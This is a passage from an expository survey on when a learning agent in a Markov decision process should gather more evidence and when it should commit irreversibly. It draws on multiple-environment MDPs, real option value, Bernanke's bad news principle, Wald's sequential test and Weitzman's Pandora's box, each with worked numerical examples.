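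*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* also combines a requirement with a long-run average reward. Its results apply to communicating and weakly communicating environments, which have only one maximal component, so the agent never has to choose between components.

The closest match is *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026). A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP in which the agent gets signals about its state but doesn't always see the state itself. The paper's method first calculates the best long-run average reward the agent can secure by staying in each end component. It then replaces the decision to settle with a single bet. If a component gives an average reward of 0.9 per step, committing to it wins the bet with probability 0.9. The agent then only has to maximise its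 chance of winning, instead of comparing endless streams of rewards. In the hub, committing to A would win with probability 0.5, and committing to B with probability 0.9 or 0.2.

This method requires every move to have some chance of revealing the agent's exact state. The hub doesn't qualify, because no number of 80%-reliable signals proves that B is good. It would qualify if, say, one in a hundred signals were infallible and the agent could tell which ones were. For problems that qualify, Asadi and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm and prove that no algorithm can be fundamentally faster in general.

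Their agent also knows all the rewards and probabilities in advance. None of these three works covers the case Křetínský and colleagues left open, in which an agent has several components to choose from and must learn the rewards in a single run.

### A list of possible environments

The agent's problem is easier to analyse if it has a finite list of environments it might be in. Raskin and Sankur introduced a model for this case, the multiple-environment MDP. It has one set of states and actions but several sets of transition probabilities, one of which is true and never changes. The agent always sees its state but is not told which set is true. Their example is a treatment guideline for two groups of patients who respond differently, when doctors cannot tell in advance which group a patient belongs to. The guideline has to work for both groups, but it can change the treatment as the patient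 responds.

The hub fits this model if the state also includes the latest signal, which is "good" with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

Two kinds of transition help the agent learn which environment it is in. A revealing transition is possible in some environments but not in others, so seeing it once rules out the others. A distinguishing transition has different probabilities in different environments. If it is possible in all of them, one observation rules none of them out, but the agent can learn from how often it happens. The signals in the hub are of this kind.

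To collect such counts safely, the agent needs a place where it can stay whichever environment is the true one. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a common end component, meaning a set of states and actions that is an end component in every environment on the list. Inside one, the agent can return to the informative action as often as it likes. It compares the observed frequency of a distinguishing transition with the frequencies it would expect, and acts on the closest match. Its chance of error is at most δ if the number of observations is at least

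N = 2 ln(1/δ) / η²,

where η is the smallest difference between the probabilities in different environments. In the hub, η is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so 17 signals are enough to bring the chance of error down to 5%. The formula is cautious, and a majority of 7 signals would actually do. But if the signals were "good" 51% of the time in one environment and 49% in the other, η would be 0.02 and the formula would give about 15,000. Raskin and Sankur add that the total time also depends on how long the agent takes to get back to the informative state after each observation.

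Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish three cases for an end component in which the agent might settle:

- **It is an end component in only some of the environments.** In the others, the same actions eventually lead out. If the agent keeps using them and never leaves, it can rule those environments out, with a small chance of error. An agent that fails to climb out of B 299 times is reasoning in this way.
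- **It is common to all the environments, and some transition inside it is distinguishing.** The agent can stay and count, as in the hub.
- **It is common to all the environments, and all its transitions have the same probabilities in each.** The agent learns nothing by staying. The hub would be like this if it gave no signals.

In the first case, the agent must also make sure that testing for one environment doesn't ruin its chances in another. One of their examples has two actions. In the first environment, repeating the first action eventually reaches the goal, but in the second it only leads around in a circle. The agent should repeat the first action many times and then, if it hasn't reached the goal, switch to the second action. This works because the first action does no harm in the second environment. With a longer list of environments, the main difficulty is finding a safe order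 in which to rule them out.

### Two card games

The decks of cards from the previous section show how much the agent can learn. When one card is missing, the player needs about 230 draws on average to identify it, and wins "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Each card seen for the first time is a revealing transition, because it rules out the environment in which that card is missing.

When the deck has one duplicate instead, the player draws that card with probability 2/53 and each of the others with probability 1/53. With a thousand draws, the player can check whether a particular card is the duplicate with less than a 5% chance of error. More draws can make that chance as small as the player wants, but never zero. Chatterjee and colleagues call this winning "limit-surely". For every probability below 1, some strategy wins with at least that probability, but no strategy wins with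 probability 1.

The hub is like the game with the duplicate. The agent can make the chance of choosing the wrong door as small as it likes, but not zero, and it has to stop collecting signals at some point to benefit from them. If the doors were not final, the agent could correct a wrong guess later, as the alternating strategy does inside a single component.

Bordais and Raskin (2026) use a smaller deck in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* to show the effect of a time limit. The deck has three cards of two types, and the player has to guess which type has two cards. Suppose the player starts 75% sure that the answer is type 2. Drawing a type 2 card raises this to 6/7, or about 86%, and drawing a type 1 card lowers it to 60%. If the player instead starts at even odds and has to guess after one draw, they should name the type they drew, which wins two-thirds of the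 time. With unlimited draws, they can bring their chance of winning as close to 100% as they want.

### Average results and worst cases

The value of learning also depends on how one scores a strategy across the environments on the list. Bordais and Raskin compare the average result, weighted by a probability for each environment, with the result in the worst environment. A strategy that wins with probability 1 by one score also does so by the other. When no strategy can get close to 1, the best strategy's worst-case score equals its average score under the least favourable starting probabilities.

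For the hub, the worst-case score gives the agent no reason to learn about B, because going straight to A guarantees 0.5 and learning first can't guarantee more. The average score favours learning first. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) instead keeps a separate expected reward for each environment. In the hub, with the reward when B is good listed first, A would score (0.5, 0.5), B (0.9, 0.2), and learning first close to (0.9, 0.5). Learning first is clearly better than A, since it gains a lot when B is good and loses almost nothing when B is bad.

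Choosing at random can also improve an agent's worst-case score. In an example from Raskin and Sankur, one of two actions reaches the goal only in the first environment, and the other only in the second. If the agent can't find out which environment it is in, either action fails completely in one of them, but choosing by coin flip succeeds half the time in each.

### How hard the best strategy is to find

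Raskin and Sankur showed that with only two environments, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether an agent can win almost surely or limit-surely. Chatterjee and colleagues extended this to any fixed number of environments. If the number can grow, both questions become PSPACE-complete. When the best probability of winning is below 1, even approximating it is NP-hard with just two environments, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Chatterjee and colleagues gave an algorithm whose memory use grows doubly exponentially, and Bordais and Raskin reduced this to exponential.

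The same questions are much harder for POMDPs, where the hidden part of the state can change over time. Several of these questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them for every POMDP.

| Question | Fixed number of environments | Any number of environments | POMDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a goal with probability 1? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Exponential time |
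| Can it get as close to probability 1 as it wants? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| What is its best probability, approximately? | NP-hard | NP-hard, at most exponential memory | Undecidable |

The difference arises because the true environment in a multiple-environment MDP never changes, so old evidence stays valid. Bordais and Raskin prove that after enough distinguishing transitions, the agent will very probably consider at least one environment almost impossible. If it gives that environment a probability of 1%, ignoring it changes the best achievable probability of winning by at most one percentage point. The agent can therefore drop environments until one is left, and then solve an ordinary MDP.

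In a POMDP, evidence can go out of date. If B could change between good and bad while the agent waited in the hub, a "good" signal from 50 steps ago might be weak evidence about B's current state. The agent could no longer rely on the number of good signals minus the number of bad ones, because the timing of each signal would also matter.

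## What it is worth to keep the choice open

The agent in the hub can never become certain about region B, however many signals it receives, so it has to compare the value of one more signal with the reward it gives up by waiting. Economists first made this comparison for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a piece of land now or later but can never restore it. If the planner will learn more about the value of the land in its natural state, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. The result holds even if the planner is not averse to risk, as long as development is permanent, the planner can postpone it, and information arrives in the meantime.

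### One signal in the hub

Suppose the agent can wait one step for one signal before it chooses a door, and its discount factor γ is 0.95. We multiply each discounted total by 1 − γ, so that a regime giving 0.5 forever scores 0.5. The agent can then compare three plans:

- If it enters B now, it scores 0.55.
- If it waits one step and then enters B whatever the signal, it scores 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5425.
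- If it waits and uses the signal, it enters B after a good signal, when B is worth 0.76, and A after a bad one, when B is worth only 0.34. The average of 0.76 and 0.5 is 0.63, so the plan scores 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.63 = 0.6185.

The second plan is foolish, but comparing it with the other two separates the two effects of waiting. Going from the first plan to the second lowers the value by 0.0075, which is the loss from delay alone. Going from the second to the third raises it by 0.076, which is the value of being able to use the signal. Economists call this gain the quasi-option value. Subtracting the loss from delay leaves 0.0685, which is the real option value, or option value for short.

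Before discounting, the agent gives up 0.15 once, by spending one step at 0.4 instead of 0.55, and expects an extra 0.08 in every later step. As the table shows, only a very impatient agent would refuse that exchange.

| Discount factor | Enter B now | Wait, ignore the signal | Wait, use the signal | Quasi-option value | Cost of delay | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0 |
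| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.584 | 0.064 | 0.03 | 0.034 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.5425 | 0.6185 | 0.076 | 0.0075 | 0.0685 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.5485 | 0.6277 | 0.0792 | 0.0015 | 0.0777 |

Waiting is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.15/0.23, or about 0.652. In the first row, waiting would lower the agent's score by 0.035, but the option value is zero because the agent can choose not to wait. These figures understate the value of staying in the hub because they leave out the option to wait for a second signal, which the next section covers.

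### Two quantities with similar names

The two option values come from separate literatures. Environmental economists developed the quasi-option value from Arrow and Fisher's argument. The other came from finance, where an option is the right to buy something later at a set price. Dixit and Pindyck made it widely known with their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997) examined how the two are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. He later argued that they are equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not.

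Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact relationship between the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value for a project that a decision maker can carry out now, later or never. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision maker waits. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of waiting, given that the decision maker will learn, and equals the best result when the choice is "now or later" minus the best result when the choice is "now or never".

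In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Carried out now, it is worth 1 on average. A decision maker who waits one period and learns the outcome pays the cost only in the good case, for a gain of 3 half the time. With discounting, waiting is therefore worth 1.5γ, or 1.35 at γ = 0.9. The option value is 0.35, which is the quasi-option value of 0.45 minus the 0.1 lost to delay. Waiting is better if γ is above two-thirds. At γ = 0.6 the quasi-option value is still 0.3, but the loss from delay is 0.4, so the decision maker should go ahead at once.

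A positive quasi-option value is therefore not by itself a reason to wait, but a positive Dixit-Pindyck value always is. If someone reports "the option value" of a decision without defining it, the reader can't tell which of the two they mean.

Traeger also shows how to correct the usual investment rule, which is to invest if the project is worth more than never investing. In the hub, entering B passes this test because it is worth 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15 more than staying forever. But an agent that stays for now can still go through a door on the next step, and even without the signal this is worth 0.5425 − 0.4 = 0.1425 more than staying forever. Adding the quasi-option value of 0.076 gives 0.2185. The agent should enter B only if its advantage over staying forever exceeds this sum, and since that advantage is 0.15, the agent should stay for now.

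### How much more than its cost a project must be worth

B's reward is fixed, but the agent doesn't know it. A steel company faces a different kind of uncertainty, because the value of a new plant keeps changing with the price of steel. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) study a firm that can pay a cost F at any time, with no deadline, to get a project currently worth V. The firm knows V's current value but doesn't know its future values, because V rises or falls by a random percentage in each short period.

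The firm's best rule is to invest when V first reaches some barrier C, which must be above F. A higher barrier brings a larger profit, C − F, but the firm has to wait longer for it and may never get it. McDonald and Siegel account for both by multiplying the profit by an average discount factor of (V/C)^β. The opportunity is then worth

(C − F) × (V/C)^β,

and the barrier that makes this as large as possible is

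C = F × β/(β − 1).

The number β is the solution greater than 1 to the equation ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0, where r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value, and δ is the share of the project's value that the firm loses each year by not owning the project.

Suppose r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, which is about the volatility of the stock market. The equation becomes 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β is 2 and the barrier is twice the cost. If a steel plant would cost $100 million to build and would be worth $100 million today, building it now gains nothing. The right to build it later is worth $25 million today if the company waits until the plant is worth $200 million. If the company instead sets the barrier at either $150 million or $300 million, that right is worth about $22 million.

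The barrier rises with volatility, from about 1.4 times the cost at a volatility of 10% to about 3.7 times at 40%. Higher volatility makes both large gains and large losses more likely, but a firm that has not yet invested can avoid the losses. The barrier is lower when waiting costs more. In one of McDonald and Siegel's cases, it falls from 2 to about 1.2 times the cost if the project loses 5% of its value in an average year. They apply the same reasoning to a canal through the Everglades, where F includes the lost value of the park as well as the cost of construction.

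"Wait until it is worth twice its cost" is nonetheless a poor rule of thumb for a learning agent. The multiple of two assumes a value that keeps moving forever, so that waiting always brings more news, whereas in the hub a few signals would settle most of what there is to learn. The rule also makes firms miss many good projects. With the numbers above, a plant worth its cost today has only a 50% chance of ever being worth twice as much, so half of the firms that follow the rule never build.

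### The bad news principle

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) derives a rule that needs no assumption about how values move. An investor should commit now only if the loss from waiting exceeds the probability that the next news will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the hub, the chance of a bad signal is one-half. After a bad signal, an agent that has already entered B is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16 worse off than if it could still choose A. Discounted by one step, the expected mistake is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.076, which is again the quasi-option value. The loss from waiting is 0.0075, so the agent should wait.

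Good signals don't appear in this calculation because the agent would have entered B anyway. Economists call this Bernanke's bad news principle, after the version of the paper published in 1983. If the signal were always right, the gain from it would be half the difference between 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.15 a step before discounting. Raising B's good reward from 0.9 to 2 wouldn't change that gain.

Dixit and Pindyck's book illustrates the principle with an investment decision. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one item a year. The item sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the option value is $173.

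The same $173 gain from waiting can be calculated without the $300 price. A firm that waits gives up $200 this year and, if the price falls, $100 a year from then on, which together are worth $700 on average. But it pays to build a year later and only if the price rises, which lowers the average present cost from $1,600 to $727. Waiting therefore saves $873 and gives up $700, a gain of $173. If the price rises, the firm collects the $300 a year whether or not it waited, so a high price of $3,000 would leave the gain unchanged.

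Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, proves that the principle holds for a project whose profit moves up or down one level at a time for as long as it runs. The firm should enter as soon as the profits it would miss by waiting until profit first rises above today's level are worth more than what it would save by paying the entry cost later. What happens at higher profits doesn't affect this decision, so a tax on only very high profits would lower the project's value without delaying the investment.

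For a learning agent, one of the principle's three limits is that waiting delays the reward from a good B, and if that reward is large enough, the delay outweighs the benefit of waiting. In the hub, with a signal that is always right and γ = 0.95, this happens once the good reward is above 6.3 a step. It can't happen in the factory example, because the price in the first year is $200 whatever comes later.

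The principle is also about bad news, which differs from a bad outcome when the news is unreliable. After a bad signal that is right 80% of the time, B still has a 20% chance of being good. If a good B gave more than 1.7 a step, that chance would make B the better choice even after a bad signal, so the signal would be worthless.

The principle applies only to an agent that would otherwise enter B. If the agent initially thought B had only a 30% chance of being good, it would otherwise choose A. Learning B's type would then gain 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.12 a step, which does depend on how good B can be. In either case, the information helps only if it shows that the choice the agent would otherwise have made is the worse one.

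This explains why an agent can be right to wait even when every commitment looks better than doing nothing, as it is here, where A and B both give more than the hub on average. In Bernanke's example, an economy that imports energy faces a new exporters' cartel that may or may not last. Investors can choose machines that save energy or machines that use a lot of it, and investment can collapse even though either kind would pay more than idle funds.

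Waiting is worth the most early on. Bernanke compares an investor's knowledge to an urn of marbles, to which the investor adds a white marble after each good result and a black one after each bad result. For an investor with 3 white marbles out of 5, one bad result lowers the estimated chance of success from 60% to 50%. An investor with 60 out of 100 would lower the estimate only to 59.4%, and so has less to gain from waiting and should commit more readily. Uncertainty that waiting won't reduce is no reason to wait. If the hub gave no signals, the agent would lose 0.0075 with every step it waited and learn nothing. An agent that can judge B only from inside is in the same situation.

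### When the prospect of learning does not favour flexibility

The irreversibility effect is economists' term for the tendency to avoid irreversible steps when more information is on the way. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof that the effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice. Better information can't lower the value of waiting, and it can't change the value of committing now, because an agent that has committed can't use it. So if waiting is best with poor information, it is still best with better information.

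Many commitments come in degrees, however. A company can build a large or a small plant, and a planner can pave over some farmland and keep the rest. Epstein shows that the planner should pave less now if better information will arrive before the next decision. The result is less clear for a person dividing their wealth between spending and saving. If they will soon learn more about investment returns, they have a reason to save more now, because they can't get back money they have spent. But they also have a reason to spend more now, because better information lets them expect to be better off later.

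Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra spending loses its appeal, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. The prospect of information makes the person save more if this is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Suppose a person spends in three periods, earns no interest in the first, and in the second makes an investment that will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter. With a risk aversion of 0.5, they should save 71.9% of their wealth in the first period if they will have to invest without knowing the return, and 73.8% if they will know it before investing. With a risk aversion of 2, knowing the return before investing lowers the share they should save from 71.1% to 70.3%.

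Epstein finds the same ambiguity for a firm that orders machines first and hires workers later, after learning more about prices. Expecting to learn more is a reason to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but it may be a reason to order more if they can't.

Economists disagree somewhat about how common such exceptions are. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that letting the planner choose any amount of development changes some conclusions about it. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, identify every kind of model in which the prospect of information has a definite effect, and show that the effect is generally ambiguous. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, but agrees that it fails when people are unwilling to shift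 spending between periods. This matters for an agent that can commit part of its resources to B, but not for the hub, where the agent either goes through a door or doesn't.

### When waiting is also irreversible

So far, an agent that waited lost only the reward for the time it waited, but waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD points out that the money spent on a policy can be as irrecoverable as the benefits lost without it. A government that requires power stations to install special equipment can't get the money back if climate change turns out to be mild. If it does nothing and climate change turns out to be severe, it can't bring back the ice sheets. Acting and waiting can therefore both have option value, so showing that one is irreversible isn't enough to decide between them.

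Suppose one step of waiting in the hub permanently lowers the rewards in both A and B by some percentage. With γ = 0.95, waiting for the signal is still worthwhile if the loss is below about 11%. Permanent damage also lowers the long-run average, so even a perfectly patient agent should not wait if the loss is above about 13%.

Rivals can also make waiting costly, depending on what they do. If other firms enter only when prices are high, they limit the gains from good outcomes. By the bad news principle, this shouldn't change when a firm invests, and Maoz uses the principle to explain John Leahy's 1993 finding that firms in a competitive market should enter at the same price as a firm that ignores its competitors. If rivals instead reduce the project's value while the firm waits, the project behaves like the one above that loses 5% a year, and the barrier moves closer to the cost.

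A rival may also take the whole opportunity, for example by launching a better product. McDonald and Siegel treat this as a constant risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless, which affects the barrier in the same way as adding the yearly risk to the discount rate. With an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, an 8% risk lowers the barrier from 2 to 1.5 times the cost, and a 50% risk lowers it to about 1.2. When the opportunity ends on a known date, as a patent does, the firm should invest on the last day if the project is worth more than it costs.

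Before hurrying, though, an agent should check which of its options is about to expire. If the door to B might close while the agent waits in the hub for its signal, waiting is still better as long as the chance of that is below about 55%. Even if the door to A is certain to close, the agent should wait, because entering B after a good signal and staying in the hub after a bad one scores 0.571, against 0.55 for entering B now.

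### Options that expire as information improves

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions made in stages, where the agent learns more and loses some of its options at the end of each stage. They call the model a maturing Markov decision process. In each stage, they separate the actions about to expire from those that will still be available later, and ask when the agent can safely postpone the second kind.

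One test of whether the agent can put off a lasting action compares the information gain with the delay loss. The information gain is the value of waiting and then choosing among the lasting actions, minus the value of choosing one of them now and carrying it out later. The delay loss is the most that the agent could lose by putting off any one lasting action. If the information gain is at least as large as the delay loss, the agent need not take any of the lasting actions now, and its best move is either an expiring action or waiting.

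For the hub, these quantities are the same as before. The information gain is 0.076. Delaying B loses 0.0075 and delaying A loses 0.005, so the delay loss is 0.0075. The hub becomes a maturing process if we add a region E that gives 0.6 a step and whose door closes after this step. The agent can ignore A and B for now and compare E with waiting. Waiting is worth 0.6185, so the agent should let the door to E close. If E gave 0.65 a step, the agent should enter it at once, before seeing any signal. A high option value therefore doesn't always mean that the agent should wait.

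If the information gain is smaller than the delay loss, the test is inconclusive, and the agent has to compare each lasting action with the best expiring one. With γ = 0.5 and no region E, the gain is 0.04 and the loss is 0.075, and the agent should enter B now. With E available at 0.6 a step, the test is still inconclusive, but E is better than B, so the agent loses nothing by leaving B for later. Liu and colleagues also prove that an agent that always leaves the lasting actions for later loses at most the delay loss minus the information gain, here 0.035.

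A test of the idea used a simulated shop that orders stock every week for 13 weeks. On Monday the shop can order from a cheap supplier at 1 per unit, with a forecast that gets the level of demand right 58% of the time. By Thursday the forecast is right 80% of the time, but only a flexible supplier at 1.5 per unit is still taking orders. All orders arrive the following Monday, so ordering from the flexible supplier on Monday has no advantage over ordering on Thursday.

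Liu and colleagues trained one set of programs that could use the flexible supplier on either day and another that could use it only on Thursday. Over ten training runs each, the restricted programs earned 2,514 on average and the unrestricted ones 2,382. A perfect planner would have earned the same under either rule, because the delay cost nothing. The difference of about 6% therefore measures how much easier the task is to learn with fewer choices, rather than the value of the information. A better indication of that value is the drop in earnings when the Thursday forecast was removed, which was 355 for the restricted programs and 286 for the unrestricted ones.

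They then added a surcharge to each unit the shop orders from the flexible supplier on Thursday, which made waiting expensive, and reduced the cheap supplier's capacity. They calculated the exact best plan for the last ordering week from 12 starting situations. The shop never needs to order early from the flexible supplier if the surcharge is at most about 0.54 per unit, or 36% of the normal price. Above that, it should order early in some situations, beginning with those where it has no stock and the forecast is for medium or high demand. At a surcharge of 1, a shop with 60 units in stock and a forecast of high demand can expect to earn 219.7 if it orders 16.8 flexible units on Monday, but at most 214.6 if it leaves all its flexible orders until Thursday.

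| Surcharge per unit | Situations (of 12) that need an early flexible order | Average loss from always waiting, last week, exact | Gain from always waiting, trained programs, all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 179 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.6 | 210 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.8 | 52 |
| 3 | 7 | 22.6 | −91 |

The last two columns differ at surcharges of 1 and 2, where always waiting is a mistake for a perfect planner but still helped the trained programs. With limited training, the programs gained more from having fewer choices than they lost by missing the early orders. Always waiting clearly hurt them only at the highest surcharge.

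Liu and colleagues also tried a more careful restriction, which removed an early order only if, according to the model, the shop could do at least as well without it. In the last-week problem with no surcharge, programs with this restriction earned 1.9 less than programs that always waited. They earned 1.3 more at a surcharge of 1 and 22.3 more at a surcharge of 3. This restriction requires a model of demand and prices, which an agent still learning about its environment may not have.

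## How much evidence to gather before committing

With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent in the hub should wait for one signal about region B. Once the signal arrives, the agent must again choose between entering a region and waiting for another signal. It needs a stopping rule, which specifies when to stop gathering evidence and commit.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic stopping rule in 1945 for an observer who must decide between two hypotheses and can make observations one at a time. After each observation, the observer works out how many times more likely it is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The observer accepts the first hypothesis if the total reaches an upper bound, accepts the second if it reaches a lower bound, and otherwise makes another observation.

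*Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) uses the same running total to model foraging animals that receive two kinds of signal. In the hub, a good signal is four times as likely if B is good as if B is bad, so it adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the total. A bad signal subtracts the same amount. The agent can therefore skip the logarithms and count the lead, which is the number of good signals minus the number of bad ones.

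Suppose the agent starts at even odds, enters B at a lead of 3, and enters A at a deficit of 3. The odds that B is good are 4³ = 64 to 1 when it enters B and 64 to 1 against when it enters A, so it chooses wrongly in 1 of 65 runs on average. Each signal moves the lead by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the right direction. The final lead averages 3 × 64/65 − 3 × 1/65, or about 2.91, in that direction, so the agent needs an average of 2.91/0.6, or about 4.85, signals. Just over half of runs stop after three signals, and about 2.5% need more than eleven.

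An agent that fixed the number of signals in advance and followed the majority would need eleven to be as accurate. It would keep collecting signals in the many runs where the first three already agreed. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) compares the two kinds of test for options with normally distributed rewards. When the permitted chance of error is very small, the fixed test needs about four times as many observations as Wald's test needs on average.

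### The best bounds when delay is costly

Wald's test doesn't specify where to put the bounds. In the hub, the agent can work them out by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Let V(d) be the agent's best discounted score at a lead of d, on the same scale as before. The agent has three choices, so V(d) is the largest of

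- 0.5, for entering A
- 0.2 + 0.7p, for entering B
- 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × [u × V(d + 1) + (1 − u) × V(d − 1)], for waiting.

Here p = 4ᵈ/(1 + 4ᵈ) is the probability that B is good, and u = 0.2 + 0.6p is the probability that the next signal is good. The formula defines each value in terms of its neighbours, so the agent starts with a rough guess and applies the formula repeatedly. If it must commit immediately, it scores 0.55 at a lead of zero. Allowing one signal raises the score to 0.6185, two to 0.623, and three to 0.635. As more signals are allowed, the score settles at about 0.643.

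| Lead | Chance that B is good | Enter A | Enter B | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.496 | Enter A |
| −2 | 5.9% | 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.504 | Wait |
| −1 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.541 | Wait |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.643 | Wait |
| 1 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.770 | Wait |
| 2 | 94.1% | 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.838 | Enter B |

The agent should enter B at a lead of 2 and A at a deficit of 3. If it had to choose at once, it would enter B whenever the chance that B is good exceeded 43%. Since it can wait for more signals, even an 80% chance is not quite enough.

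The bounds are uneven because waiting to double-check gives up more reward before entering B than before settling for A. At a lead of 2, B is worth 0.859, so another step in the hub gives up 0.459. At a deficit of 2, the agent would otherwise take A, so another step gives up only 0.1. Missing a good B loses 0.4 a step and entering a bad one loses 0.3, but this difference isn't what makes the bounds uneven. If a bad B gave 0.1, both errors would lose 0.4 and the best bounds would not change.

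As a result, the agent enters B in about 6.2% of the cases where B is bad, but fails to enter it in only 1.5% of the cases where B is good. It uses 3.85 signals on average. Small mistakes in the bounds matter little, since stopping at a lead or deficit of 2 scores 0.641, almost as much as the best rule.

### When delay costs nothing

Waiting does not lower the agent's long-run average, so the agent can always do better on that measure by requiring more evidence before it commits. The table shows the results when the agent uses the same bound in both directions.

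| Lead or deficit at which the agent stops | Chance of error | Signals on average | Long-run average | Score with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.63 | 0.619 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 0.679 | 0.641 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 0.695 | 0.632 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.3 | 0.6997 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 16.7 | 0.6999997 | 0.532 |

The long-run average can come as close as the agent likes to 0.70, the value of knowing B's type in advance, but it never reaches it, because every finite lead leaves some chance of error. For every stopping rule there is a better one that waits longer, so no policy is best by this measure. An agent that kept waiting for this reason would never commit and would get 0.4 forever, less than if it had picked a door at random.

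The table also shows that an agent can be too cautious. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that insists on a lead of 10 scores 0.532, which is worse than the 0.55 it would get by entering B without any evidence.

The agent can decide when to commit in two simple ways. It can choose how much of the long-run average it is willing to lose. If a loss of 0.001 per step is acceptable, a lead of 5 is enough, and reaching it takes about eight signals. Or it can discount future rewards slightly. With γ = 0.99, the best rule is to enter B at a lead of 3 and A at a deficit of 4, which scores 0.682.

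A known end date also determines how much evidence the agent should gather. If the agent has 1,000 steps in total and doesn't discount, the best equal bounds are a lead or deficit of 5. With a million steps, they are 10. Each extra point of lead divides the chance of error by about four, so the agent needs only twice as many signals for a thousand times as many steps. Bui, Johari and Mannor (2011), in *Committing Bandits*, find that when a decision maker experiments with several options and then has to stick with one, the best length for the experiment also grows in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of steps.

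### When more observations cannot help

Sometimes an agent can tell in advance that observations after a certain point will not be worth their cost. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study an agent that chooses between a known reward and an uncertain one, and has to travel to whichever it picks. At regular intervals it receives a noisy measurement of the uncertain reward, with a standard deviation of σ. After j measurements, one more can improve the expected reward by at most

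σ / √(2πj(j + 1)).

For σ = 1, this limit is 0.28 after the first measurement and 0.04 after the tenth. If the agent loses 0.1 each time it waits and almost nothing by travelling, no measurement after the fourth can be worth waiting for. If it can lose up to 0.05 by travelling, this is guaranteed only after the eighth, because it may avoid some of that loss by moving while it waits. If it can lose more by travelling than by waiting once, there is no such guarantee.

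The hub has no such limit. If a hundred signals cancel out, the agent is back at even odds, and the next signal is worth as much as the first. In the model of Wang and colleagues, evidence that stays inconclusive for a long time suggests that the two rewards are nearly equal, so the choice hardly matters. In the hub, B is either much better or much worse than A, however long the signals take to show which.

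In simulations, delay is most often worthwhile when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and the agent loses little by waiting. When the quality of the measurements depends on where the agent is, it is often best to move somewhere it can measure more accurately before deciding. A steel company does something similar when it builds a small pilot plant, which gives it better information about a new process than news from other firms would, without committing it to that process.

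### Choosing among many regimes

A company with a dozen untried processes must also decide which to investigate first. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem, which he called Pandora's box. Each of several closed boxes contains an unknown reward. The agent knows the probabilities of the rewards each box might contain, and it can pay to open any box. It can stop at any time and take one reward from the boxes it has opened.

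*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example with three boxes. One is already open and contains 10. The first closed box contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. The second contains 18 with probability one-fifth, and otherwise nothing. Each closed box costs 1 to open. If the agent could open only one, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6 for the second. But the agent can open both. If it starts with the first and opens the second only when the first is empty, it expects to net 11.3, compared with 11.4 if it starts with the second.

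Weitzman's rule finds the right order without comparing every possible plan. It gives each box a reservation value, which is the amount the agent would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be exactly break-even. For a box with reward v and opening cost c, the reservation value G is the solution to

expected value of max(v − G, 0) = c.

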